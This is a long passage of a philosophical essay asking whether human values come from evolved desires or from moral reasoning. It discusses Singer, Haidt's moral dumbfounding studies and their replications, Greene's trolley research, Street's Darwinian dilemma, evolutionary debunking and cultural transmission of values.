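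One explanation is that people use a mental shortcut. When most of their judgements fit a pattern and a few don't, they assume the exceptions are errors and replace them with what the pattern implies. This works well in geometry. A strip of carpet 18 metres by 2 may look bigger than a piece 6.5 metres by 6. But people's judgements of size mostly follow area, and the strip covers 36 square metres while the other piece covers 39. Anyone who learns the areas will give up the first impression.

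A simple calculation shows when the shortcut is reasonable. Suppose that Anna has made twenty judgements, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being mistaken. If the true principle conflicts with exactly k of them, the probability of that many mistakes is

C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k judgements out of twenty. One misfit has a probability of about 0.38, so it is no reason to reject the principle. Eight misfits have a probability of about three in a million. But if each judgement has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability of eight misfits rises to about 11 per cent. The less Anna trusts her intuitions, the more of them she can set aside for the sake of a simple principle.

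This calculation only works if moral judgements can be mistaken. We can check which carpet is bigger by cutting one up and laying the pieces on the other, but we can't check Singer's principle like that. A moral realist can say that intuitions are attempts to perceive moral facts. Someone who rejects realism might say that an intuition is mistaken if the person who has it would give it up on reflection, but she may give it up because she used the shortcut. The shortcut would then help create the standard that seems to justify it. Two people who use the shortcut might also adopt different theories, and it isn't obvious that either has made an error.

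People sometimes reclassify the exceptions instead of discarding them. Someone who has always valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian and start to say that honesty is good because lies make people miserable. She is as honest as before, but she now calls honesty a means instead of a final value. Someone who asks only about her theory might think her values have changed enormously, while her friends may notice no difference.

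An answer to the question *What’s the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain’s Reward System?*, posted online in 2022, compares moral philosophy to a negotiation between older and newer values. Suppose a person learned as a child not to steal, and later comes across utilitarianism, which might justify robbing a bank if the money would make enough people happier. She can reject the theory, use it only where her rule about stealing gives no guidance, such as in choosing which charity to support, or adopt a version of it that includes a rule against stealing.

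The older value remains in all three cases, so this description of moral philosophy is consistent with the desire-based view. Anna's case is harder for that view to explain because she gave up her older opinion.

### Whether professed principles change what people do

A sceptic could say that Anna's principle isn't really one of her values. On this view, people keep acting for the many different reasons they always had, and endorse a simple moral theory because it helps them win arguments and find allies. Every simple theory recommends extreme behaviour if followed all the way, and very few of its adherents behave like that. Even when someone's behaviour matches the theory, the behaviour may have come first. For example, a man might lose his taste for meat and only later form ethical objections to eating it.

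One reply is that the part of a person that reflects has limited power over what she does. Someone may eat too much although she consciously wants to eat less. She would take a pill that let her control her appetite, and her behaviour would then match what she already wanted. It would be strange to conclude from her overeating that she doesn't value her health. Similarly, a lazy and rather selfish utilitarian might choose to become a much better one if he were offered the chance.

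This reply shows that the strength of a motive is a poor measure of its authority, but not that the weaker motive came from reasoning. The woman's wish to be healthy probably rests on ordinary desires, such as not wanting to be ill. A person also probably does not contain a separate reflecting self with values of its own. The woman's fears, habits and tastes all influence her conscious decisions, and she may want the pill because she is afraid of looking greedy.

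Still, people do sometimes bind themselves. They lock their phones in timed boxes, and Anna has set up a standing order so that she doesn't have to decide every month whether to give. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits Singer's essay with helping to inspire the modern effective giving movement. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a share of their income, so it has an interest in saying this, and some of its donors might have given anyway. But people who only wanted to win arguments probably wouldn't give away a tenth of their salary for life. Experiments on moral reasoning give better evidence about how common such changes are.

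### An argument in four premises

If reflection can change what people endorse, one might go further and argue that it is the main source of their idealised values:

1. A person's idealised values are what she would endorse, which may differ from what moves her now.
2. When people inspect their drives, they treat many of them as behaviour to manage and not as values.
3. Drives are local. They give no guidance about distant people, future populations or unfamiliar kinds of mind.
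4. Principles drawn from philosophical intuitions fill this gap.

Therefore, idealised values come mainly from moral philosophising and not from consequentialist drives.

Most people would accept premise 1 in simple cases. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld asks how we could consider the values of beings in distant parts of the universe whom we can never contact. He therefore has to decide which of a being's preferences to count. In one of his examples, a thirsty woman asks for a man's glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned.

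Like Williams's man with the bottle of petrol, she needs a fact, not moral philosophy. Oesterheld distinguishes this from idealising someone's preferences by moral argument. People who eat meat may change their minds when they learn how slaughterhouses work, or when they hear an argument that contains no new facts, such as Singer's pond. He worries that some of these arguments are closer to tricks. In the extreme case, a religious text might hypnotise its reader. The result can also depend on which argument a person hears first, and Oesterheld cites a 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order of thought experiments affected even philosophers' judgements.

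Oesterheld also warns that people tend to idealise others in the direction of their own opinions. He suspects that many environmentalists would be less keen to preserve wild nature if they thought more about the suffering of wild animals. But he recognises that an environmentalist could say that Oesterheld would love nature if he spent more time contemplating it. A mother could claim that everyone would put her son first if they knew him as well as she does. Oesterheld's solution is to idealise each person in the way that person would want, although he admits that finding out what they would want would be very difficult. Someone who wants to know the facts and otherwise be left alone might keep nearly all of her basic desires. Premise 1 is therefore acceptable, but it doesn't imply that idealisation has to involve moral philosophy.

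Premise 2 is right about some drives. People try to manage their jealousy, their temper and their appetite for sugar, and few think they would lose something valuable if these became weaker. But they don't treat their love for their children this way.

People can also try to manage a drive that they ought to trust. In a 1974 essay, Jonathan Bennett discussed Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slave-owning society and believes he is helping to steal someone's property. When he has the chance to give Jim up, he can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak. Most readers think the sympathy that stops him is the best thing about him. Huck does very little reasoning, and more of it might have changed his principles, but the example still shows that a drive doesn't lose its authority just because someone wants to suppress it on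 principle.

In an account of values that he quotes in the discussion about the brain's reward system, Gloor considers someone choosing between a cosy weekend at home and a skiing trip. If she decides to ski, "warm and cosy" starts to look lazy, and being cold and tired becomes a chance to build resilience. Gloor thinks that whether a pull is a bias or a fundamental value depends on the person's other motives and her picture of herself. If he is right, people who inspect their drives partly decide which ones to count as values, and might have decided differently.

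The evidence for premise 3 is mixed. People often care differently about near and distant things. Oesterheld gives the example of voters who want to legalise cannabis but would be uncomfortable if their own daughter smoked it regularly. Psychologists explain such differences with construal level theory, which holds that people think concretely about what is close to them and abstractly about what is distant in time, space or social terms.

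Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, offers a more general reason to think that inherited and early desires leave gaps. People have limited minds and start life without a complete picture of the world, so they run into situations they have never considered and can't already have an attitude to. For example, no one in 1800 had a view about what to do with frozen embryos.

However, desires can bear on a new question without settling it. In another of Ammann's examples, a child who hates all violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to think that only a powerful state can keep the peace. The child's dislike of violence is relevant to both views but doesn't determine which one the child will adopt. Sympathy likewise extends to famine victims in photographs, and even to characters in novels.

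Oesterheld describes research by Bain and colleagues (2013) that suggests people have attitudes to the distant future without having worked out a theory of it. Participants imagined what society would be like in 2050 if, for example, cannabis became legal or governments limited climate change. Only the expectation that a change would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted whether they supported it now. Oesterheld doesn't put much weight on this. The researchers did not ask about overall welfare, so participants might have valued kindness as a sign of other good things, and results in social psychology often fail to replicate. But premise 3 seems too strong. Drives usually give some guidance about remote matters, though often not enough to decide between the options.

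According to Premise 4, principles can supply what is missing. Population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off they should be, shows how hard this can be. Suppose n people have welfare levels w₁ to wₙ. One principle is to maximise the total, T = w₁ + … + wₙ, and another is to maximise the average, T/n. When n is the same in two options, both principles rank them the same way, because dividing two totals by the same number can't change which is larger. All of Anna's judgements about a fixed group of people therefore fit both principles equally well.

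A future of 10 billion people who each have welfare 10 has a total welfare of 100 billion and an average of 10, while a future of 100 billion people who each have welfare 2 has a total of 200 billion and an average of 2. The principles rank these futures differently, and we can't use judgements about ponds to decide which principle to follow. People can consult their intuitions about large populations directly, but many find that these are weak or contradict each other.

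A more basic difficulty is that the intuitions may come from the drives that the argument is meant to exclude. If Anna had felt no sympathy for any child, she would probably not have judged that she must wade into the pond. The principle she drew from this judgement goes well beyond her sympathy, since it applies to people for whom she feels nothing, but it still seems to come at least partly from a drive.

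Even if we accept all four premises, they support a narrower conclusion than the argument's. Premises 3 and 4 are about remote matters. Our values about these may well come mostly from reasoning, but the premises give Anna no reason to think that her concern for her own children comes from philosophy or needs to.

Oesterheld and Gloor, who write about concern for the most distant beings imaginable, do not draw the wider conclusion either. Oesterheld would count every preference that guides a being's actions, moral or "mammalian", and he looks to biological and cultural evolution for clues about what other evolved beings value. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor suggests using surveys of moral intuitions to estimate how common different value systems would be if accidents, such as who founded a movement, hadn't favoured some of them. This makes sense only if intuitions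 play a large part in producing value systems, as premise 4 implies, but Gloor does not claim to know how large. At the end of the piece, he lists as open questions what people's intuitions are and how groups such as LessWrong would have developed with different founders.

### How reasoning could produce a motive

A principle that fits Anna's intuitions might still not motivate her. Hume would say that it can do so only if it serves a passion she already has. Several philosophers have tried to explain how it could motivate her without serving such a passion.

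In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepts that whenever someone acts intentionally, we can say that she wanted to. But he distinguishes desires that come over us, such as hunger, from desires that we arrive at by deciding. If a hungry person finds nothing appetising in the fridge, she forms a desire to go shopping because she sees a reason to go. That reason depends on her hunger, but Nagel thinks that some reasons don't depend on any present desire. A person who knows that she will need money when she is old has a reason to save now, even if she doesn't currently care about her old age. If she sees the reason and saves, we can say that she wants to provide for her old age, but this only means that the reason moved her.

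Nagel applies the same reasoning to other people. If someone carelessly hurts Anna, she dislikes it, but she also thinks he had a reason not to do it. He had that reason because it hurt, not because it hurt *Anna*. She then has to admit that other people's pain gives her reasons too. Nagel thinks she could deny this only by losing sight of the fact that she is one person among others who are just as real.

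A Humean can answer that people who save for their old age have a standing concern for their own future, and that some people lack it. Like the appeal to calm passions, this answer is hard to test. Nagel's account is most plausible when a person showed no sign of the desire before she saw the reason. Anna may be such a case, although she had always sympathized with people in front of her.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that an animal's desires govern what it does, while a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. The person needs an answer before she can act, and she finds it in her conception of who she is, for instance a mother, a doctor or a citizen. If she could not act on the desire and still be that person, she is obligated not to act on it. On this account, reflection is how a person accepts or rejects desires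 she already has. It therefore seems better suited to rejecting Anna's wish for status than to giving her a concern she never had. But Korsgaard also argues that anyone who values herself as a mother, a doctor or the like must value her own humanity, and therefore everybody's.

In a reply printed in the same book, G. A. Cohen objected that a member of the Mafia can pass Korsgaard's test. The mafioso thinks of himself as a man of honour, reflects on his duty to take revenge, and endorses it wholeheartedly. Korsgaard accepts that he has an obligation of a sort, but thinks further reflection would show him that he has to give up the role. This answer depends on her argument about humanity, which many philosophers reject. Without that argument, reflective endorsement can give authority to almost any value that is part of how a person sees herself.

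Both accounts describe someone who can already state the reason for her new aim. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who can't do this yet. Ammann summarises her view with the example of someone who wants to enjoy fine cooking before he is able to. He has only a vague, indirect idea of what is good about it, and he acts on that idea hoping to understand it properly. Callard thinks this process is rational because he is guiding himself towards the new value. By contrast, the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change what people care about in ways they could not have foreseen.

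One could object that such people change only their superficial values. Ammann considers Garry, who works hard to appreciate poetry and eventually loves it. Perhaps he always valued pleasure and has just found a new source of it, in the same way that someone who wants chocolates loses interest in a yellow box when he hears it is empty, but still wants chocolates. If so, Garry should drop poetry as soon as he finds something more enjoyable. Many people who love an art would refuse that exchange, which is some evidence for Callard, although they might refuse out of habit or because they don't believe anything else would be as good.

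Gloor's account of life goals allows the desire-based view to explain more. He thinks people try to meet deep needs, such as belonging or respect, and that their beliefs and self-image are partly strategies for meeting them. Sometimes people come to identify with a goal more than with the needs that led them to it, as may have happened to Tom with his joinery. According to Gloor, moral reflection starts to guide people only when they stop judging what strangers should do in thought experiments and picture themselves as someone who wants to do good.

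People choose life goals much as they choose careers, by comparing their future with one goal to their future with another. They only have to be satisfied with the decision when they make it, even if they don't expect the goal to make them happiest. Gloor adds that a new identity is less likely to last if it conflicts with the person's needs from the start. If Anna's friends had mocked her for giving, or if giving a tenth had meant skipping meals, she might have found the argument less convincing after a few months. On this account, her needs affected which principles she could live by, but we can't infer from them what she now cares about.

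### Attachments that need no argument

Under the strongest version of the reflection-based view, even Anna's love for her children becomes a value only when she finds a reason to endorse it. Bernard Williams thought that this gets the order wrong. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he discusses a man who can save only one of several people in danger, including his wife. A moral philosopher might say that he may save her because morality permits people to save their wives in such situations. Williams replies that this gives the man "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that his only thought would be that she was his wife.

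Williams makes a similar point about the projects and relationships that give people a reason to go on living. Some utilitarians ask people to give these up whenever doing so would produce more good overall. Williams argues that without them, a person might have no reason to care about anything, including morality, so it is unreasonable to expect anyone to sacrifice them to improve the world.

Defenders of impartial principles usually reply that a person can have a justification for loving someone without thinking about it at the time. In 1984, Peter Railton described a husband who cares about his wife directly, but who would try to change his way of life if he came to believe it did more harm than good. Such a husband would not think about morality as he pulled her out of the water. I think this answers Williams's complaint about the extra thought, but not all of his worries. If the husband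 concluded that the marriage was doing too much harm, he would have to try to love his wife less, and she might reasonably want more security than that.

This does not mean that every drive has authority unless a principle rules it out. Neither Quinn's radio man nor someone who can't stop eating sweets has a project in Williams's sense. Williams also doesn't say that attachments must be unreflective, and a person may come to live for a cause she first heard about in an argument. If Anna keeps giving for thirty years, makes friends through it, and follows what happens to the clinics she supports, she may no longer need Singer's principle to see why they matter.

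## Whether reasoning shapes values or only justifies desires

If Anna's certainty about the child in the pond comes from evolved sympathy, one could argue that the reflection-based view reduces to the desire-based one. The argument is that reflection starts from intuitions and tests them only against other intuitions. Since intuitions express evolved feelings, whatever reflection produces is evolved feeling too.

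The argument has a gap, because a process can start from evolved feelings and still end with an aim that none of them supports. Defenders of the desire-based view could reply that moral reasoning rarely changes a verdict and mostly defends one that people have already reached through feeling. They might instead argue that reasoning does change verdicts but can't escape the influence of evolution, since people reason with judgements that evolution shaped.

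### Reasoning after the verdict

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) makes the first argument with a story. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story say at once that the siblings did something wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They predict that the siblings will suffer, then remember that the story rules this out. Many end by saying they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is.

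In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a moral intuition is a verdict that arrives suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of the steps that led to it. When someone hears about Julie and Mark, an intuition causes her judgement. If anybody asks her why, she looks for arguments to support the judgement she has already made, like a lawyer defending a client. Her arguments may influence her friends, but mostly by triggering new intuitions in them. They may also adopt her judgement just because they are her friends.

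He gives four reasons for doubting that reasoning usually causes moral judgements:

1. People evaluate words, faces and strangers within a fraction of a second, so a process exists that could produce moral judgements without conscious reasoning.
2. When people do reason, they tend to defend what they already believe or what suits their relationships.
3. They make up explanations for their judgements afterwards and sincerely take these to be the real causes.
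4. Moral behaviour varies with moral emotion more than with moral reasoning.

For example, in a 1979 study that Haidt cites, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the findings that supported their views and looked hard for faults in the others.

Much of this evidence comes from research on non-moral judgements, so Haidt presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. He also allows for exceptions. A person may reason her way past her first intuition, especially if it is weak and she has time to think, and he suspects philosophers do this more than most people. She may also imagine herself in someone else's position and have a second intuition that conflicts with the first.

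Anna's opinion about the coat was probably weak enough to count as an exception. But Haidt's model also allows that her friend's story made her picture a drowning child, and that her feeling about that child then carried over to children abroad. If so, the same argument without the child would have left her unmoved. The model also implies that when someone reasons her way to a verdict against a strong intuition, she usually still has the intuition, so she says one thing and feels another.

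Fine objects in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that an intuition may come from earlier reasoning that has become automatic. Someone who thought hard about racist jokes at twenty may wince at one at forty without thinking. A psychologist who measured only how fast he winced would miss the earlier reasoning that led to his reaction.

### Whether people really have no reasons

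In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) gave that name to what happens when people stubbornly keep a moral judgement although they are puzzled to find no reasons for it. An interviewer told 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, siblings who have sex, and then argued against the students' answers. If a student said that the siblings would be hurt, the interviewer pointed out that they weren't. The share of students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end, so about two thirds still condemned it.

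Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have reasons but stopped mentioning them because the interviewer kept ruling them out. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

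The researchers then repeated the original interview, with some changes, on 28 students. Twenty-one disapproved of the act, and none of those who heard the counterargument changed their verdict. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which by the usual standard meant they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said afterwards that they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer asked why they had dropped their reasons, most said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur.

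In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students several times over a semester. They counted a student as lacking reasons only if the student believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her condemnation, another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

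McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that the reason caused the judgement. Suppose Pat refuses to go swimming because it is too much effort. His friend then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat says "exactly". He endorses this reason, but it isn't why he refused. The researchers therefore credited participants with a reason only if they had also mentioned it in their own words before seeing the counterarguments.

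In their largest experiment, 88 of 502 people recruited online said that the siblings' behaviour was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. All but nine of the 88 agreed with at least one of Royzman's principles when the questionnaire presented it, so under Royzman and colleagues' method, 79 would count as having had reasons. But to count as having a reason under McHugh and colleagues' final criteria, people also had to apply a principle about harm consistently, and 69 of the 88 were classed as truly dumbfounded.

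The best evidence for the stricter criteria comes from the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. Of these, 66 also endorsed a principle that would have condemned it, so agreement with such principles is evidently a poor guide to what drives people's verdicts. The consistency test is less convincing because it relied on whether people thought boxing and contact sports were wrong, and someone can object to the risks of incest without objecting to either. McHugh and colleagues accept that people might hold narrower principles about harm than the one tested.

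Earlier experiments in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found similar rates, with 16 to 20 per cent of participants admitting they had no reason. Later studies also found dumbfounding in China, India, and North Africa and the Middle East. Dumbfounding therefore probably occurs, but only in a minority of people, and in response to a story written to produce it. Most people have a strong aversion to incest, while Haidt expects reasoning to matter most when an intuition is weak. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about questions on which people's feelings are weak or divided, such as how much to give to strangers abroad.

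### Two routes to a moral judgement

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger role than Haidt does. According to his dual-process theory, people reach moral judgements through both quick emotional responses and slower deliberation, which can favour opposite verdicts. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) likewise attribute moral judgement to several psychological systems rather than to intuition alone.

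Greene's best-known examples are two cases from moral philosophy. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is acceptable. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think this is wrong, although again one person dies and five live. In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of people considering such dilemmas. Dilemmas about harming someone up close produced more activity in areas that researchers associate with emotion. Other researchers later found that patients with damage to a region that helps generate social emotions are unusually likely to approve of pushing the man.

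Greene goes on to argue that people should trust some of their intuitions less:

1. People condemn pushing the man because of an automatic emotional response.
2. This response depends partly on whether the killer uses the force of his own muscles. People object less to dropping the man through a trapdoor by pulling a switch.
3. Whether someone kills with his muscles or with a switch makes no moral difference.
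4. So the response is an unreliable guide, and philosophers who construct theories of rights to fit it are rationalising a feeling.
5. Deliberate thought about consequences does not depend on this response, and it favours saving the five.

The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the argument depends mostly on its third premise. That premise is a moral judgement, which brain scans cannot establish. A defender of rights can also reply that people condemn the push because it uses the man as a means to save the others, and that the role of muscular force shows only that people also respond to other things.

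If Berker is right, Greene's argument is less scientific than it looks but a better example of moral reasoning. A person who accepts it compares two cases, finds no difference she is willing to defend, and stops trusting a strong feeling. Anna did much the same with the two children.

However, as Hume would point out, the calculation in the fifth premise motivates only someone who already cares whether people die. Greene accepts this, and suggests that a milder kind of emotion gives each life a weight that people can add up, while the footbridge case triggers an emotion more like an alarm. On this account, reasoning lets people act on a mild concern when a stronger feeling opposes it. This gives reasoning a larger role than Haidt usually allows, but it doesn't show that reasoning created the concern.

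### Reasoning with judgements that evolution shaped

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, grants that reflection has greatly changed what people think is valuable. She argues against moral realism, but part of her argument also seems to count against the view that values come from reflection.

Street begins with the influence of natural selection. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, to help their relatives, to put their own children before strangers and to return kindnesses. They could have thought the opposite, but creatures who regarded danger as a reason to approach would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks selection acted on older, wordless tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that these tendencies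 influenced what people judged once they had language. She doesn't think genes specify a judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you". If humans had evolved to live like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, even our most careful judgements would probably have been different.

Now suppose that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. Street asks how selection is related to these truths.

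The realist could say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the independent truths about value. In that case, Street says, we are like a sailor who wants to reach Bermuda but lets the wind and tides set his course. We might reach the truth by luck, but most of our value judgements would probably be false.

The realist could also say that natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped independent moral truths. Street thinks a better explanation is that moral judgements helped our ancestors survive by linking situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. The judgement that one should return favours, for example, encouraged cooperation, which benefited our ancestors whether or not the judgement was true. This explanation is simpler because it does not require independent moral truths, and it makes clear how the judgement was useful.

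A realist might answer that reflection can correct any distortion natural selection introduced into our evaluative judgements. Street replies that we can assess some of these judgements only by relying on others. If selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we use to make corrections, and centuries of reflection won't have brought us any closer to the truth.

Several philosophers have defended realism against this argument. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) holds that T. M. Scanlon's version of realism needs no such tracking, although it faces another form of the dilemma. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common response, that the same argument would undermine realism about reasons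 for belief, and few people want to say that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes.

The reflection-based view can survive even if these defences fail. Street concludes that we should give up independent moral truths, but not reflection. She prefers theories on which a person's reasons for action depend on her own attitudes, such as what she would judge in reflective equilibrium. On these theories, there is no independent moral truth for Anna to miss, and if reflection leads her to equal concern, nothing in Street's argument makes this a mistake. The argument does imply that Anna's starting point was contingent, and that a reflective lion, starting from different attitudes, might never have reached equal concern.

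### How reasoning could go beyond its origins

Peter Singer has long compared ethics to mathematics. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he accepts that the ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but argues that once people can reason, they may follow an argument to a conclusion that does not help them pass on their genes.

Counting probably helped our ancestors notice that a child was missing or choose the tree with more fruit. But anyone who can multiply and divide can also work out that the prime numbers never end. If you multiply the primes in any finite list, such as 2, 3 and 5, and add 1, the result (here 31) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime. Natural selection explains why people can follow this proof, but they accept its conclusion because the proof is sound.

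Singer thinks moral reasoning began in disputes within small groups. Someone who wanted the others to take her side had to give a reason they could accept, rather than just say she wanted all the meat. She might say that whoever kills the animal gets the first share, but then she had to let the same rule apply when someone else made the kill. People who are used to giving such reasons can ask why only members of their own group should count. If they find no good answer, they have an argument for counting outsiders too, even though their ancestors gained nothing from doing so.

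The comparison with mathematics shows that the origin of an ability doesn't limit what people can do with it, but not that moral reasoning leads everyone to the same place. People who understand the proof about primes can't find a way to reject it, but Anna's brother understood the argument about the two children and rejected it by deciding that distance matters. Singer must also claim that the brother is mistaken about distance, and on Street's account the brother can test that claim only against his other evaluative judgements.

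A defender of the desire-based view could also say that people in Singer's story were motivated at every stage by a desire for others' support. This explains why people started to give impartial reasons, but it explains less well why someone would apply those reasons to foreigners when her own group would prefer that she didn't.

### Using the origin of a value to reject it

People who make evolutionary debunking arguments infer from a value's origin that we have no good grounds for holding it. Someone who gives up a value because of such an argument has changed her values by reasoning, even though the premise that our values are products of evolution seems at first to favour the desire-based view.

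In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) describe debunking arguments as among the best empirical arguments for changing our values, and ask what these arguments imply for the values people should give to AI. To explain how the arguments work, they adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill that produces this belief. The belief could still be true, but you would have held it whatever the facts were, so you no longer have grounds for it.

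Some versions of the argument target all moral values, and others only a few. The narrower ones that Dale and Saad mention include arguments against retribution and against favouring our own species. Suppose Anna wants a burglar to suffer even if his punishment will deter nobody. She then learns that our ancestors may have benefited from being vengeful because others were afraid to cross them. This would explain her wish whether or not the burglar deserves to suffer. If she has no other grounds for thinking that he does, she may stop regarding his suffering as good, although she may still feel satisfaction when he gets a long sentence.

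Anna's reasoning differs from the procedure that Richard Brandt expected to make mistaken desires fade, which was to picture the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Anna may picture the burglar's suffering that way and still want it. She rejects the wish because she holds that a value needs some support besides the advantage it gave her ancestors. No basic desire seems to be a desire to meet that standard.

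As with the pond and the coat, it is hard to apply the standard consistently, because selection also explains why Anna loves her children. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 (cited by Dale and Saad) that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, since selection probably didn't favour equal concern for everyone. One could reply that equal concern is an extension of sympathy, which selection did favour. And if we had to reject every value with an evolutionary explanation, we might have nothing left to reason from, because debunking arguments can remove values but can't supply new ones.

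In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tested whether a debunking argument could change people's judgment of Julie and Mark. Some participants read that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it leads to children with birth defects, a risk that does not apply to siblings who use contraception. Others read a feeble argument that more lovemaking means more love in the world. The good argument made participants more tolerant of the siblings than the feeble one did, but only if they had to think for a while before they answered. This was a single experiment on a single story, but if its result is right, a good argument can change the judgment that is supposed to show people's indifference to reasons, as long as they have time to consider it.

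### Values that people absorb from those around them

People pick up many values from those around them, rather than inheriting them as drives or reaching them by argument. Haidt reports that in some health-conscious circles, people regard those who eat cheeseburgers and milkshakes as morally inferior to those who eat salad. They learned from their friends to see fat as a vice. A dislike of milkshakes did not evolve by natural selection, and probably few of these people reasoned their way to the view from a principle.

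Children copy others even when they can see no point in it. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, with some useless steps included. When the box was transparent and the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children mostly copied everything. A species that learns like this can pass on customs and ideals that nobody has examined.

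It is hard to prove that culture causes people to hold different values, because societies also differ in wealth, laws and ancestry. The division of Germany is one of the best natural experiments. After the Second World War, the occupying powers split a country with one language and a largely shared history, and for four decades East Germans lived under communism and West Germans under capitalism. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln studied surveys from after reunification, when both groups had the same national government. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to think that the state should provide for people who are ill, old or unemployed. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer, and it shrank over time.

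Some of the difference may have other causes. East Germans were poorer, so they had more to gain from a generous state, although the researchers tried to adjust for this. Other economists have since shown that the two regions already differed before the war, for instance in the size of their working classes. Answers to a question about the role of the state may also reflect beliefs about what works rather than what people value for its own sake.

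Reactions to harmless offences are closer to final values. In 1993 Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt, but in both countries poorer participants were more likely than well-off students to call the acts universally wrong rather than matters of taste. Since the groups agreed about the harm, they seem to have disagreed about whether anything besides harm matters. Social class was not randomly assigned, however, so the study can't isolate what caused the disagreement.

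The desire-based view can explain why people absorb the values around them. They want approval, as Tom did when he adopted his grandfather's standards. But people want approval in Leipzig as much as in Munich, so this desire can't explain why people in the two cities came to approve of different things. To predict someone's values, we need to know where they grew up as well as their basic desires.

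Cultural differences are also a problem for the reflection-based view. Street thinks culture and upbringing probably explain most of the differences between people's verbal judgements about what they ought to do. If so, Anna and a woman raised in another society may start with different intuitions and reason equally well from them. Reflection might lead them to agree, but it could also leave each with a more consistent version of what she learned as a child.

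### Whether moral arguments change what people do

If reflection shapes values, one might expect it to show in how professional ethicists live, since they spend years on moral arguments. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that, overall, ethicists behaved no better than other professors. They surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields at American universities about voting, keeping in touch with their mothers, giving to charity, answering students' emails and eating meat. They could check some of the answers, for example by looking at voting records or sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students.

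The results on meat fit Haidt's prediction that people can reason their way to a verdict without changing how they feel. Ethicists were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, but they were not detectably less likely to have eaten some at their last evening meal. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study in German-speaking countries, they again found that ethicists behaved much like everyone else, except that they condemned eating meat more strongly and also reported eating less of it.

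The surveys have the advantage of covering people who have reflected for a long time, but these people chose to become ethicists. The job may attract people who enjoy arguments but have no special wish to be good, and who would have behaved worse than their colleagues without philosophy. Academic ethicists also spend much of their time on questions with little bearing on everyday choices, such as whether to phone one's mother.

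Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer randomly divided students in large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the other read and discussed one on charitable giving. Students in the first group became more likely to say that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is wrong. According to campus card records for some of the students, those in the first group also bought less meat after the class, while purchases in the other group hardly changed.

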